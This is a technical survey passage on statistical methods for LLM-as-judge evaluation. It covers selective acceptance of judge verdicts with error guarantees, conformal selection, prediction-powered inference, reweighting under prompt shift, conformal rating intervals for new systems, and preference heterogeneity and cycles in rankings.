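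The assumption does affect the procedure's power, the share of cases it accepts. Suppose the judge is overconfident about one type of question, so that 4 of its 40 most confident verdicts are wrong. The strictest threshold fails, and the procedure stops without accepting anything, even if a looser threshold with 10 disagreements in 200 cases would have passed. Because it accepts nothing, the user makes no false claim.

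Jin and colleagues propose learning a better measure of confidence. They prompt the judge with many subsets of the annotators' examples and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network. The network trains on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and is penalized unless it gives the first a higher confidence by at least a margin γ. A wider margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve, so they adjust γ during training. Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the network will put a new pair in the wrong order.

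For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 42% with simulated annotators to 34%. Random guessing would give 50%. The next table shows the results in a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with a 15% limit and δ = 0.1. HH-RLHF is a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

| Data | Accepted, simulated annotators | Runs that met the limit | Accepted, learned confidence | Runs that met the limit |
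|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The learned measure accepts two to six percentage points more cases, a modest gain, but it needs far more data. The network trained on about 3,000 cases per data set in addition to the 500 in the calibration set, and each case needs a label showing whether the judge agreed with people. If the method uses every subset of five examples from each of five annotators, it also needs 155 prompts per comparison instead of five.

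The success rates on TL;DR and HH-RLHF are harder to explain. About 90% of runs should meet the limit whatever the measure of confidence, apart from chance variation in the test sets. With the judge's plain probability as the measure on HH-RLHF, the cascade accepted 58.6% of cases and met the limit in none of the 1,000 runs. If the splits were random, a confidence measure that doesn't track disagreement can't be the cause, because the calibration cases would have shown the same high disagreement and the thresholds would have failed. A difference between calibration and test cases, or a mistake in the code, seems more likely. Jin and colleagues don't explain the figure, and their method raises the success rate without restoring the guarantee.

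### SCOPE and its error bound

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, replace the binomial test with a simpler count. Their method looks at every threshold and takes the loosest one for which

disagreements ≤ α × accepted cases − 1

In the example above, a 10% limit allows up to 25 disagreements in 260 accepted cases. SCOPE would therefore use the threshold of 0.80, which the binomial test rejected. It also doesn't stop at the first failure, so a few errors among the most confident verdicts don't prevent it from considering lower thresholds.

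SCOPE measures confidence by asking the judge about each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. SCOPE treats this as a nearly even verdict, although either query alone would look confident. The method needs the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

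Badshah and colleagues claim that if calibration and new cases are exchangeable, the error rate among accepted judgments is at most α on average over calibration sets. Their proof wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases after the threshold has been chosen. Because the threshold was fitted only to the calibration cases, the error rate among accepted judgments will tend to be lower for those cases than for new ones.

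The bound itself can fail. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. With a 10% limit, the rule is satisfied if the ten most confident verdicts in the calibration set are all correct, since 0 ≤ 0.1 × 10 − 1. This happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and SCOPE then accepts some new verdicts, of which 20% are wrong, twice the limit. For most calibration sets SCOPE accepts nothing, so those sets don't lower the error rate among accepted verdicts.

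The failure matters most when confidence is uninformative or calibration cases are few. In the experiments, with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and data set. With averages this close to the limit, many individual splits probably exceeded it. A user has only one calibration set, so the method of Jung and colleagues offers more protection, but it results in fewer acceptances.

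The acceptance rate falls steeply as the limit tightens. The next table gives the acceptance rates on MT-Bench for two judges that disagreed with people on about a quarter of all cases.

| Limit on disagreement | Accepted, Qwen2.5-7B | Accepted, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

At the 10% limit, the share of judgments accepted on Chatbot Arena ranged from 43% to 58% across four judges. On RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers, it ranged from 59% to 98%, because the stronger judges were already close to the limit without abstaining.

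Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a baseline that keeps the observed disagreement below α. The gain must come from the confidence measure, because SCOPE's rule is stricter by one disagreement and, with the same confidence scores, would never choose a looser threshold than the baseline. The baseline used the judge's plain probability, while SCOPE used the average over both orders.

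### Selecting outputs with a bounded share of bad ones

Sometimes a team wants to know which of a model's outputs are good enough to use, without comparing them to alternatives. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that generates reports from chest X-rays and wants to pass only the reliable ones to doctors. The user defines what counts as a good output and needs a set of reference cases for which people have supplied the information to check whether outputs meet that definition. The user keeps some of these cases for calibration and uses the others to train a model that predicts whether an output is good from available features, such as how much repeated outputs resemble one another.

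Each new output then receives a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high) / (number of calibration outputs + 1)

Here "score" means predicted quality. A small p-value means that few bad outputs scored as high as the new one. If the new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, the probability that it is bad and has a p-value of t or less is at most t, even if the predictor is poor.

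Selecting every output with a p-value below 0.10 wouldn't keep the share of bad ones below 10%. If 1,000 outputs include 500 bad ones, up to 100 bad outputs could pass, and they might be most of the selection. The method therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction from 1995. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ αk/m

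and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values. The next table shows the best six of ten new outputs, with 199 calibration outputs and α = 0.10. The other four have p-values above 0.10.

| Output | Bad calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | αk/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 3rd | 6 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| 4th | 7 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 5th | 11 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
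| 6th | 19 | 0.100 | 0.06 |

The largest k that meets the condition is 4, so the procedure selects the top four, including the 3rd, even though its own p-value is above its limit. The reasoning is easier to see for the whole selection. Bad outputs that score as well as the 4th make up about 8 in 200 of all outputs, so we would expect 0.4 of them among ten new outputs, which is 10% of the four selected.

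The guarantee covers the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad outputs among those selected, where a batch with no selections counts as zero. It holds in finite samples under exchangeability, regardless of the predictor's quality. But the rate is an average over many batches and calibration sets, so the share in a single batch can be much higher. For example, if every output is bad, the procedure meets a 10% limit by selecting nothing in at least 90% of batches, but everything it selects in the remaining batches is bad.

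Gui and colleagues distinguish this rate from the expected number of bad selections divided by the expected number of selections. No useful method can bound that ratio in general, because when every candidate is bad, the ratio equals 1 whenever there is any chance of selecting something. SCOPE is meant to bound essentially this ratio, and it fails in the counterexample above for the same reason.

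Gui and colleagues report the share of good outputs that their method selected. On TriviaQA, about 75% of the answers by LLaMA-2-13B-chat were good, meaning that their wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. With a 5% error limit, the method selected about half of the good answers, or roughly 40% of all answers. Only about half of the answers by OPT-13B, an older model, were good, and the method selected almost none of them.

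They recommend a reference set of a few hundred cases, but at strict limits a set that size gives coarse results. In their main experiments, 70% of the reference set went to tuning and training, which leaves 150 of 500 cases for calibration. The smallest possible p-value is 1/151, so with 500 new answers and a 5% limit, the procedure selects either nothing or at least 67 answers.

Neither application used direct human judgments of the outputs. For the X-ray reports, software labeled 14 findings in each generated report and in a radiologist's report, and the generated report counted as good if at least 12 labels matched. Gui and colleagues suggest using human evaluations in future work. The method would also work for a judge's pairwise verdicts, if a verdict counted as bad when a person disagreed with it.

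### From accepted judgments to a ranking

Accepting the judge's confident verdicts and having people judge the rest can reverse a ranking, even when the error rate is within its limit, if the errors mostly favour one system. The first section showed this, and Badshah and colleagues give a similar warning.

Having people judge the remaining cases reduces the possible shift but doesn't remove it. If the judge accepts 70% of the comparisons between A and B at a 10% error rate, and all its errors go against A, A's share drops by 0.7 × 0.10 = 7 percentage points, from 54% to 47%.

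Tightening the limit reduces the possible shift but sends more cases to people. The next table combines the acceptance rates of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench with this worst case, assuming the limit holds for each system's comparisons.

| Limit on disagreement | Share that people must judge | Largest possible error in a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.8% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 45.7% | 5.4 points |
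| 15% | 21.0% | 11.9 points |
| 20% | 5.0% | 19.0 points |

In the running example, A's win rate is six points above B's, so each estimated win rate must be within three points of its true value to guarantee that A ranks above B. Of these limits, only 5% is strict enough, and it would require people to judge nearly everything.

The worst case is more severe if one calibration set covers many systems, because the error limit then applies only to the accepted comparisons as a whole. With 12 systems compared equally often, each takes part in a sixth of the comparisons. If 7% of all comparisons are wrong and every error involves system B, then 42% of B's comparisons are wrong, and its win rate could be off by as much as 42 percentage points. To rule this out, an evaluator has to calibrate separately for each system, which multiplies the number of human labels needed.

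Ranking by the accepted verdicts alone can also put the wrong model first, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of cases, on which people prefer A 48% of the time, and abstains on the rest, where they prefer A 68% of the time. People prefer A 54% of the time overall, but B wins most of the accepted verdicts. Accepted cases do differ from the others in practice. In the Arena data, for example, people agree with each other more on the accepted cases.

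An evaluator can fix both problems by having people also judge a random sample of the accepted cases, then applying PPI. With 70% of cases accepted and a 10% error rate, 400 such labels are enough to estimate the net effect of the judge's errors on A's overall share to within about 2.2 points at 95% confidence, instead of the 7 points that the limit allows. These labels should be new, because the procedure chose the threshold based on the judge's good performance on the calibration cases, so those cases will tend to understate its errors.

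If people check samples of both the accepted and the abstained cases, they don't have to judge every abstained case. For the earlier pair that people split 52 to 48, human votes alone would take 4,900 comparisons to reach 80% power. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of cases, agrees with people on 90% of those, errs equally in both directions, and does no better than chance on the rest. Its overall agreement is then 78%, and PPI with a single weight would need about 3,360 human comparisons. The evaluator would need only about 2,540 by sampling the two groups separately, giving the judge no weight on the abstained cases, and taking 58% of the human comparisons from the accepted group. By contrast, if people judged all the abstained cases in a set of 10,000, they would make 3,000 comparisons and the estimated win rate could still be off by 7 points.

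Used this way, the threshold only determines how the evaluator divides the human labels. It doesn't need a certified error rate, because a badly placed threshold makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

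## When the human comparisons come from other systems, prompts or people

PPI removes a judge's bias only if the human comparisons come from the population the conclusion is about, and often they don't. For example, a developer may want to rank a system that no one has compared with any other, or a hospital may have to rely on votes that strangers cast on their own prompts.

### A new system with no human votes

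In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) estimate a new system's human rating from judge comparisons alone. They then use earlier systems, which have both human and judge-based ratings, to measure how much such estimates typically differ from the human ratings.

Their ratings use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies the Bradley-Terry score by about 174 and adds a constant. A system with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their comparisons. If people prefer A to B 54% of the time, as in the running example, A leads by 28 points.

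The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, once in each order, and the average difference is s. The usual next step is to record a win, loss or tie. With eight judges and 55 models from Arena, this gave nearly the right order but exaggerated the gaps, overrating strong models and underrating weak ones. The average error was 45.9 points. Kargi and Salinas instead convert s into a probability:

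P(people prefer the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−cs)

Kargi and Salinas use human votes between the other systems to fit c, which sets how much of a win a given lead counts as. The new system therefore needs no human votes. At c = 0.5, a lead of half a point counts as 0.56 of a win and a lead of four points as 0.88. A Bradley-Terry fit to these fractions places the new system among the older ones. When Kargi and Salinas held out each of the 55 models in turn, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

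Most of the gain seems to come from making the outcomes less extreme, and little from the size of the score difference. Counting every judge win as 0.75 of a win gave an average error of 17.5 points. But Kargi and Salinas found the 0.75 by looking at the held-out errors, which nobody can do for a new system.

The interval comes from *split conformal prediction*. For each earlier system, the method divides the error in its judge-derived rating by that rating's standard error. With 27 earlier systems and a 90% target, it takes the 26th smallest of these ratios, q, and reports the new system's rating plus or minus q standard errors. If q is 4 and the standard error is 9 points, the interval extends 36 points each way.

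If the new system is exchangeable with the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to have any of the 28 ranks. It therefore has a 26/28 chance, or about 93%, of being no larger than q, whatever errors the judge makes. A 90% interval needs at least 9 earlier systems, and a 95% interval at least 19.

The next table shows results for five of the judges, averaged over five random splits of the models.

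| Judge | Average error (Elo) | Median width of 90% interval, wins and losses | Median width, probabilities | Coverage, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.6 | 212 | 74 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4 | 244 | 75 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 249 | 133 | 94.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 21.0 | 235 | 143 | 96.4% |

Even the narrowest intervals extend 37 points each way, which is more than A's lead over B. Intervals that wide can separate a new system from an older one only if the new system would win at least 55% of comparisons between the two. About 240 human votes between the new system and closely matched older ones would give an equally narrow interval, and 64 votes would give one about as wide as the widest. Many developers could realistically collect that many votes instead.

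The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over systems. Suppose one new system in ten has been trained to score well with LLM judges. The intervals could miss for all of those systems and cover all the others, and the guarantee would still hold. A developer who knows their system was trained this way can't rely on the 90% figure.

Some ordinary practices also break exchangeability. A developer who builds 20 versions and submits the one the judge rates highest will tend to pick a version that the judge overrates. Another such practice is giving the new system more judge comparisons than the earlier systems had. Four times as many would halve its standard error, and so the width of its interval, without reducing the judge's bias.

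Kargi and Salinas tested how well the intervals carry over to newer models. When they applied the q from the original 55 models to a newer Arena collection, coverage fell to 71.2%. Recomputing q from models in the newer collection restored coverage to 94.0%. They also calibrated on models that appeared before a cutoff date and evaluated those that appeared later, using three cutoffs in May 2025. Coverage averaged 93.0%, but the median interval width was 129 points.

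The conformal interval allows the judge's bias to differ between systems, and requires only that the new system's bias be typical of the earlier systems' biases. It therefore assumes less than using one set of error rates for all systems, which Fiedler found can reverse a comparison.

To partly check whether a new system is exchangeable with earlier ones, an evaluator can sort the earlier ones by date and developer. If the judge overrates the most recent systems, or those from its own model family, a new system of that kind isn't exchangeable with the rest. The evaluator can then calibrate only on similar systems, chosen before looking at their errors, or collect human votes on the new one.

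### Prompts from a different mix

A correction learned on one mix of prompts can fail on another if the judge's bias depends on the type of prompt. Suppose a product's prompts will be half coding and half chat, but only 20% of the prompts people labelled are coding.

| | Coding | Chat | Labelled sample (20% coding) | Target (50% coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 64% | 44% | 48% | 54% |
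| Judge prefers A | 56% | 52% | 52.8% | 54% |
| Judge minus people | −8 points | +8 points | +4.8 points | 0 |

On the target prompts, the judge's two biases cancel, so its estimate of 54% is correct. Full-weight PPI subtracts the 4.8 points of bias measured on the labelled sample and gives 49.2%, which puts B ahead. The human labels alone give 48%, which is slightly less accurate.

*Reweighting* fixes this by multiplying each labelled case by

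w = share of its type in the target / share of its type in the labelled sample

Coding cases get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and chat cases 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted bias is then 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 8 = 0, and the corrected estimate is 54%. The calculation resembles the weighting for adaptive sampling, but the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities because no platform recorded them.

Reweighting costs precision. The number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative is

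(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example, 400 labels give an effective sample size of 256. If only 2% of the labelled prompts were about coding, it would be about 31. If none were, reweighting could not correct for the missing coding prompts. The *overlap* condition rules this out by requiring every type of prompt in the target to appear among the labelled ones. If people never labelled a type that makes up a tenth of the target prompts, A's overall win rate could lie anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide, even with perfect data on the other types.

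Reweighting also assumes that labelled and target prompts of the same type are alike. "Coding" may be too broad a type if the product mostly handles database queries and the labelled prompts are mostly about web pages. Narrower types make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer labels for each type.

An evaluator can check for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell labelled prompts from target prompts by their text. If the classifier does no better than chance on new prompts, the two mixes are similar in every way it can detect. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate the weights from its output. With equal numbers of both kinds in training, a prompt that the classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

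It also helps to calculate the gap between the judge and people separately for each type. If the gap is the same for every type, full-weight PPI is correct without reweighting. PPI with a tuned weight still needs reweighting, because it includes only part of the change in the judge's average between the two mixes.

Changing the prompts can also make the judge less useful. Kargi and Salinas repeated their experiment on ComparIA, a collection of French-language comparisons. For two judges from the Qwen family, a larger score difference no longer meant much more agreement with people. Using probabilities instead of wins and losses lowered these judges' rank correlation with the human ratings, from 0.85 to 0.66 for one and from 0.81 to 0.58 for the other. The second judge also reversed its choice in 46.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, a warning sign that an evaluator can detect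 without human votes. For five other judges, the formula that converts scores into probabilities was almost the same for French, but the intervals needed a new value of q, which raised their coverage from 82.4% to 94.6%.

If human votes cover many types of prompt, an evaluator can estimate a separate ranking for each type. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each Bradley-Terry score depend on features of the prompt:

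strength of system i on prompt x = aᵢ + bᵢ · x

Here aᵢ is the system's general strength, x lists the prompt's features, and bᵢ lists the effect of each feature on that system. They fit this to Arena votes on ten models, excluding ties and using ten category tags as features. They build rank sets from intervals for the differences in strength. The next table gives some estimated ranks, with 95% rank sets in brackets.

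| Model | Code | Real world | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 1 (1–4) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 2 (1–6) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 9 (4–10) | 1 (1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 7 (4–10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

Grok-4's rank sets for specificity and problem solving don't overlap, so no single rank describes it well. Most of the other sets are too wide to support a choice between models. The 95% coverage applies to each set separately, so about five of the 100 sets (ten models in ten categories) could be wrong. Grok-4's first place on specificity is the most striking of the 100 results, so a claim about it needs simultaneous coverage.

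The columns describe prompts with a single tag, but real prompts often have several, so the formula assumes that the effects of tags add up. Going beyond the observed prompts is even riskier. Avelar Menendez and colleagues show that as a feature such as prompt length grows, the models' general strengths stop mattering and the ranking depends only on the feature's effects. In a test with five older models, the data couldn't distinguish those effects, so every rank set widened to 1–5 for extremely long prompts. The wider sets account for uncertainty about the effects of length, but not for the possibility that the straight-line formula is wrong.

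### A pooled ranking may match no group

Suppose a population contains two equally large groups whose win rates for three systems are as follows.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.475 |

B comes first in the pooled ranking although neither group ranks it first. A company that has to ship one system to everyone may well want B, but a company that can offer each group its own system should ship A and C, and the pooled ranking would mislead it.

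To check, the evaluator can rank the systems separately within each group that might matter, as Petrova and colleagues did for age groups. If the rankings differ and the voters don't match the target population, the evaluator can weight people in the same way as prompts. This also requires overlap between the voters and the target population, because weighting only students' votes can't show what surgeons prefer if surgeons have different tastes.

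Weighting can't help when the target depends on how strongly people feel and each person votes only once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each system on each task, and votes according to

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B))

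where u_A and u_B are that person's utilities, and β, the same known number for everyone, determines how closely votes follow them. The target is the ranking by average utility.

Suppose β is 4 and, on some task, 30% of people prefer A by a utility difference of 1.0 while the other 70% prefer B by 0.4. A's average utility is then higher than B's by 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02. The first group votes for A 98% of the time and the second group 17%, so A gets only 41% of the votes.

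In a different population, everyone might prefer B by 0.09. A would again get 41% of the votes, but now B has the higher average utility. If each person votes once, the two populations produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart, however many people vote.

Asking each person twice would separate these two populations, because a person's two votes would agree 79% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. But other pairs of populations give the same results even with two votes per person. With d votes per person, the data reveal only the first d moments of the distribution of p, a person's probability of voting for A. The difference in utility is proportional to the log-odds of p, which no polynomial in p matches exactly. Aiyer and Shao can therefore construct, for any d, two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings.

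The difference in average utility between the systems in such populations can shrink exponentially as d grows. The number of votes needed from each person on each task therefore grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must resolve. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this rate and give three that achieve it. One of them uses the series

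ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

with q = 1 − p. Since pᵏ is the chance that A wins k votes in a row, repeated votes can estimate each term without bias. If A wins w of a person's d votes, the estimate of that person's utility difference is

[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w))] / β

where a bracket with no terms counts as zero. Averaging this over people gives the ranking. The constant hidden in the logarithmic rate can be large, however. In the example with β = 4, this estimate needs about 50 votes per person to put A first, because the series converges slowly when people vote almost unanimously. Another of the methods draws a random number of votes for each person and scales up the later terms to compensate. In one set of simulations at β = 1, it used between 1 and 2.24 votes per person on average, though it still had to ask a few people many more times.

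How much this matters in practice depends on β. By a similar approximation argument, a simple majority of single votes orders two systems correctly whenever their average utilities differ by more than about 0.02 at β = 1, or about 0.17 at β = 4.

Public platforms don't collect the data that these methods need. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's data from January 2024 contain 240,000 votes by 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes need not be on the same prompt and pair of systems. People who are asked the same question again also remember their first answer, which violates the model's assumption that votes are independent.

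The most doubtful assumption is that everyone has the same β. This means a person who always votes for A is taken to have a stronger preference than one who wavers, but the consistent voter may only be reading more carefully. If β varied between people in unknown ways, even unlimited repeated votes couldn't separate care from strength of preference. Asking people how much better the preferred answer is would supply some of the missing information, though they may use the rating scale differently.

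None of this affects a win rate, which counts each vote equally by definition. One vote per person is enough to estimate it, so an evaluator who doesn't need to measure strength of preference can avoid the problem by using a win rate.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no ranking represents. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three systems in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

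When preferences form a cycle, win rates and Bradley-Terry scores can rank the same items differently. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 55%. A platform collects 100 votes on A against B and 1,000 on each other pair.

| System | Win rate | Rank | Bradley-Terry score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.575 | 1 | −0.15 | 3 |
| B | 0.450 | 3 | 0.22 | 1 |
| C | 0.475 | 2 | −0.07 | 2 |

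The two rankings are opposites. A has a high win rate because it beats B by a large margin. That pair counts for half of A's win rate but contributes few votes to the Bradley-Terry fit, which relies mainly on the other two pairs, in which B beats C and C beats A. Weighting the pairs equally in the fit would make the two rankings agree.

Equal weighting doesn't remove the cycle. C ranks above B by win rate even though 60% of people prefer B to C, and B would rank above C if the company withdrew A. Someone who only has to choose between B and C should therefore use the votes on that pair rather than the ranking.

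Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of four LLM judges, which compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge, but 33–50% of documents had at least one. The second figure is much higher because eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cycle among them is enough to count the document.

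These cycles had little effect on the overall rankings. The design was balanced, and for every judge, win rates and Bradley-Terry scores agreed equally well with the human ranking. Two methods designed to handle cycles matched the human ranking on one more of the 28 pairs of systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. The judges' disagreement with people was a much larger problem, since one judge's ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the human one. Cycles in a judge's verdicts on single documents don't show how often people's pooled preferences between systems form cycles.

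An evaluator can test for cycles that matter by comparing each pair's observed result with the result the Bradley-Terry scores predict. In the example, the scores predict that A beats B 41% of the time, but people prefer A 70% of the time. With 100 votes on that pair, the difference is too large to be explained by chance. In that case, the evaluator should publish the results for each pair next to the ranking.
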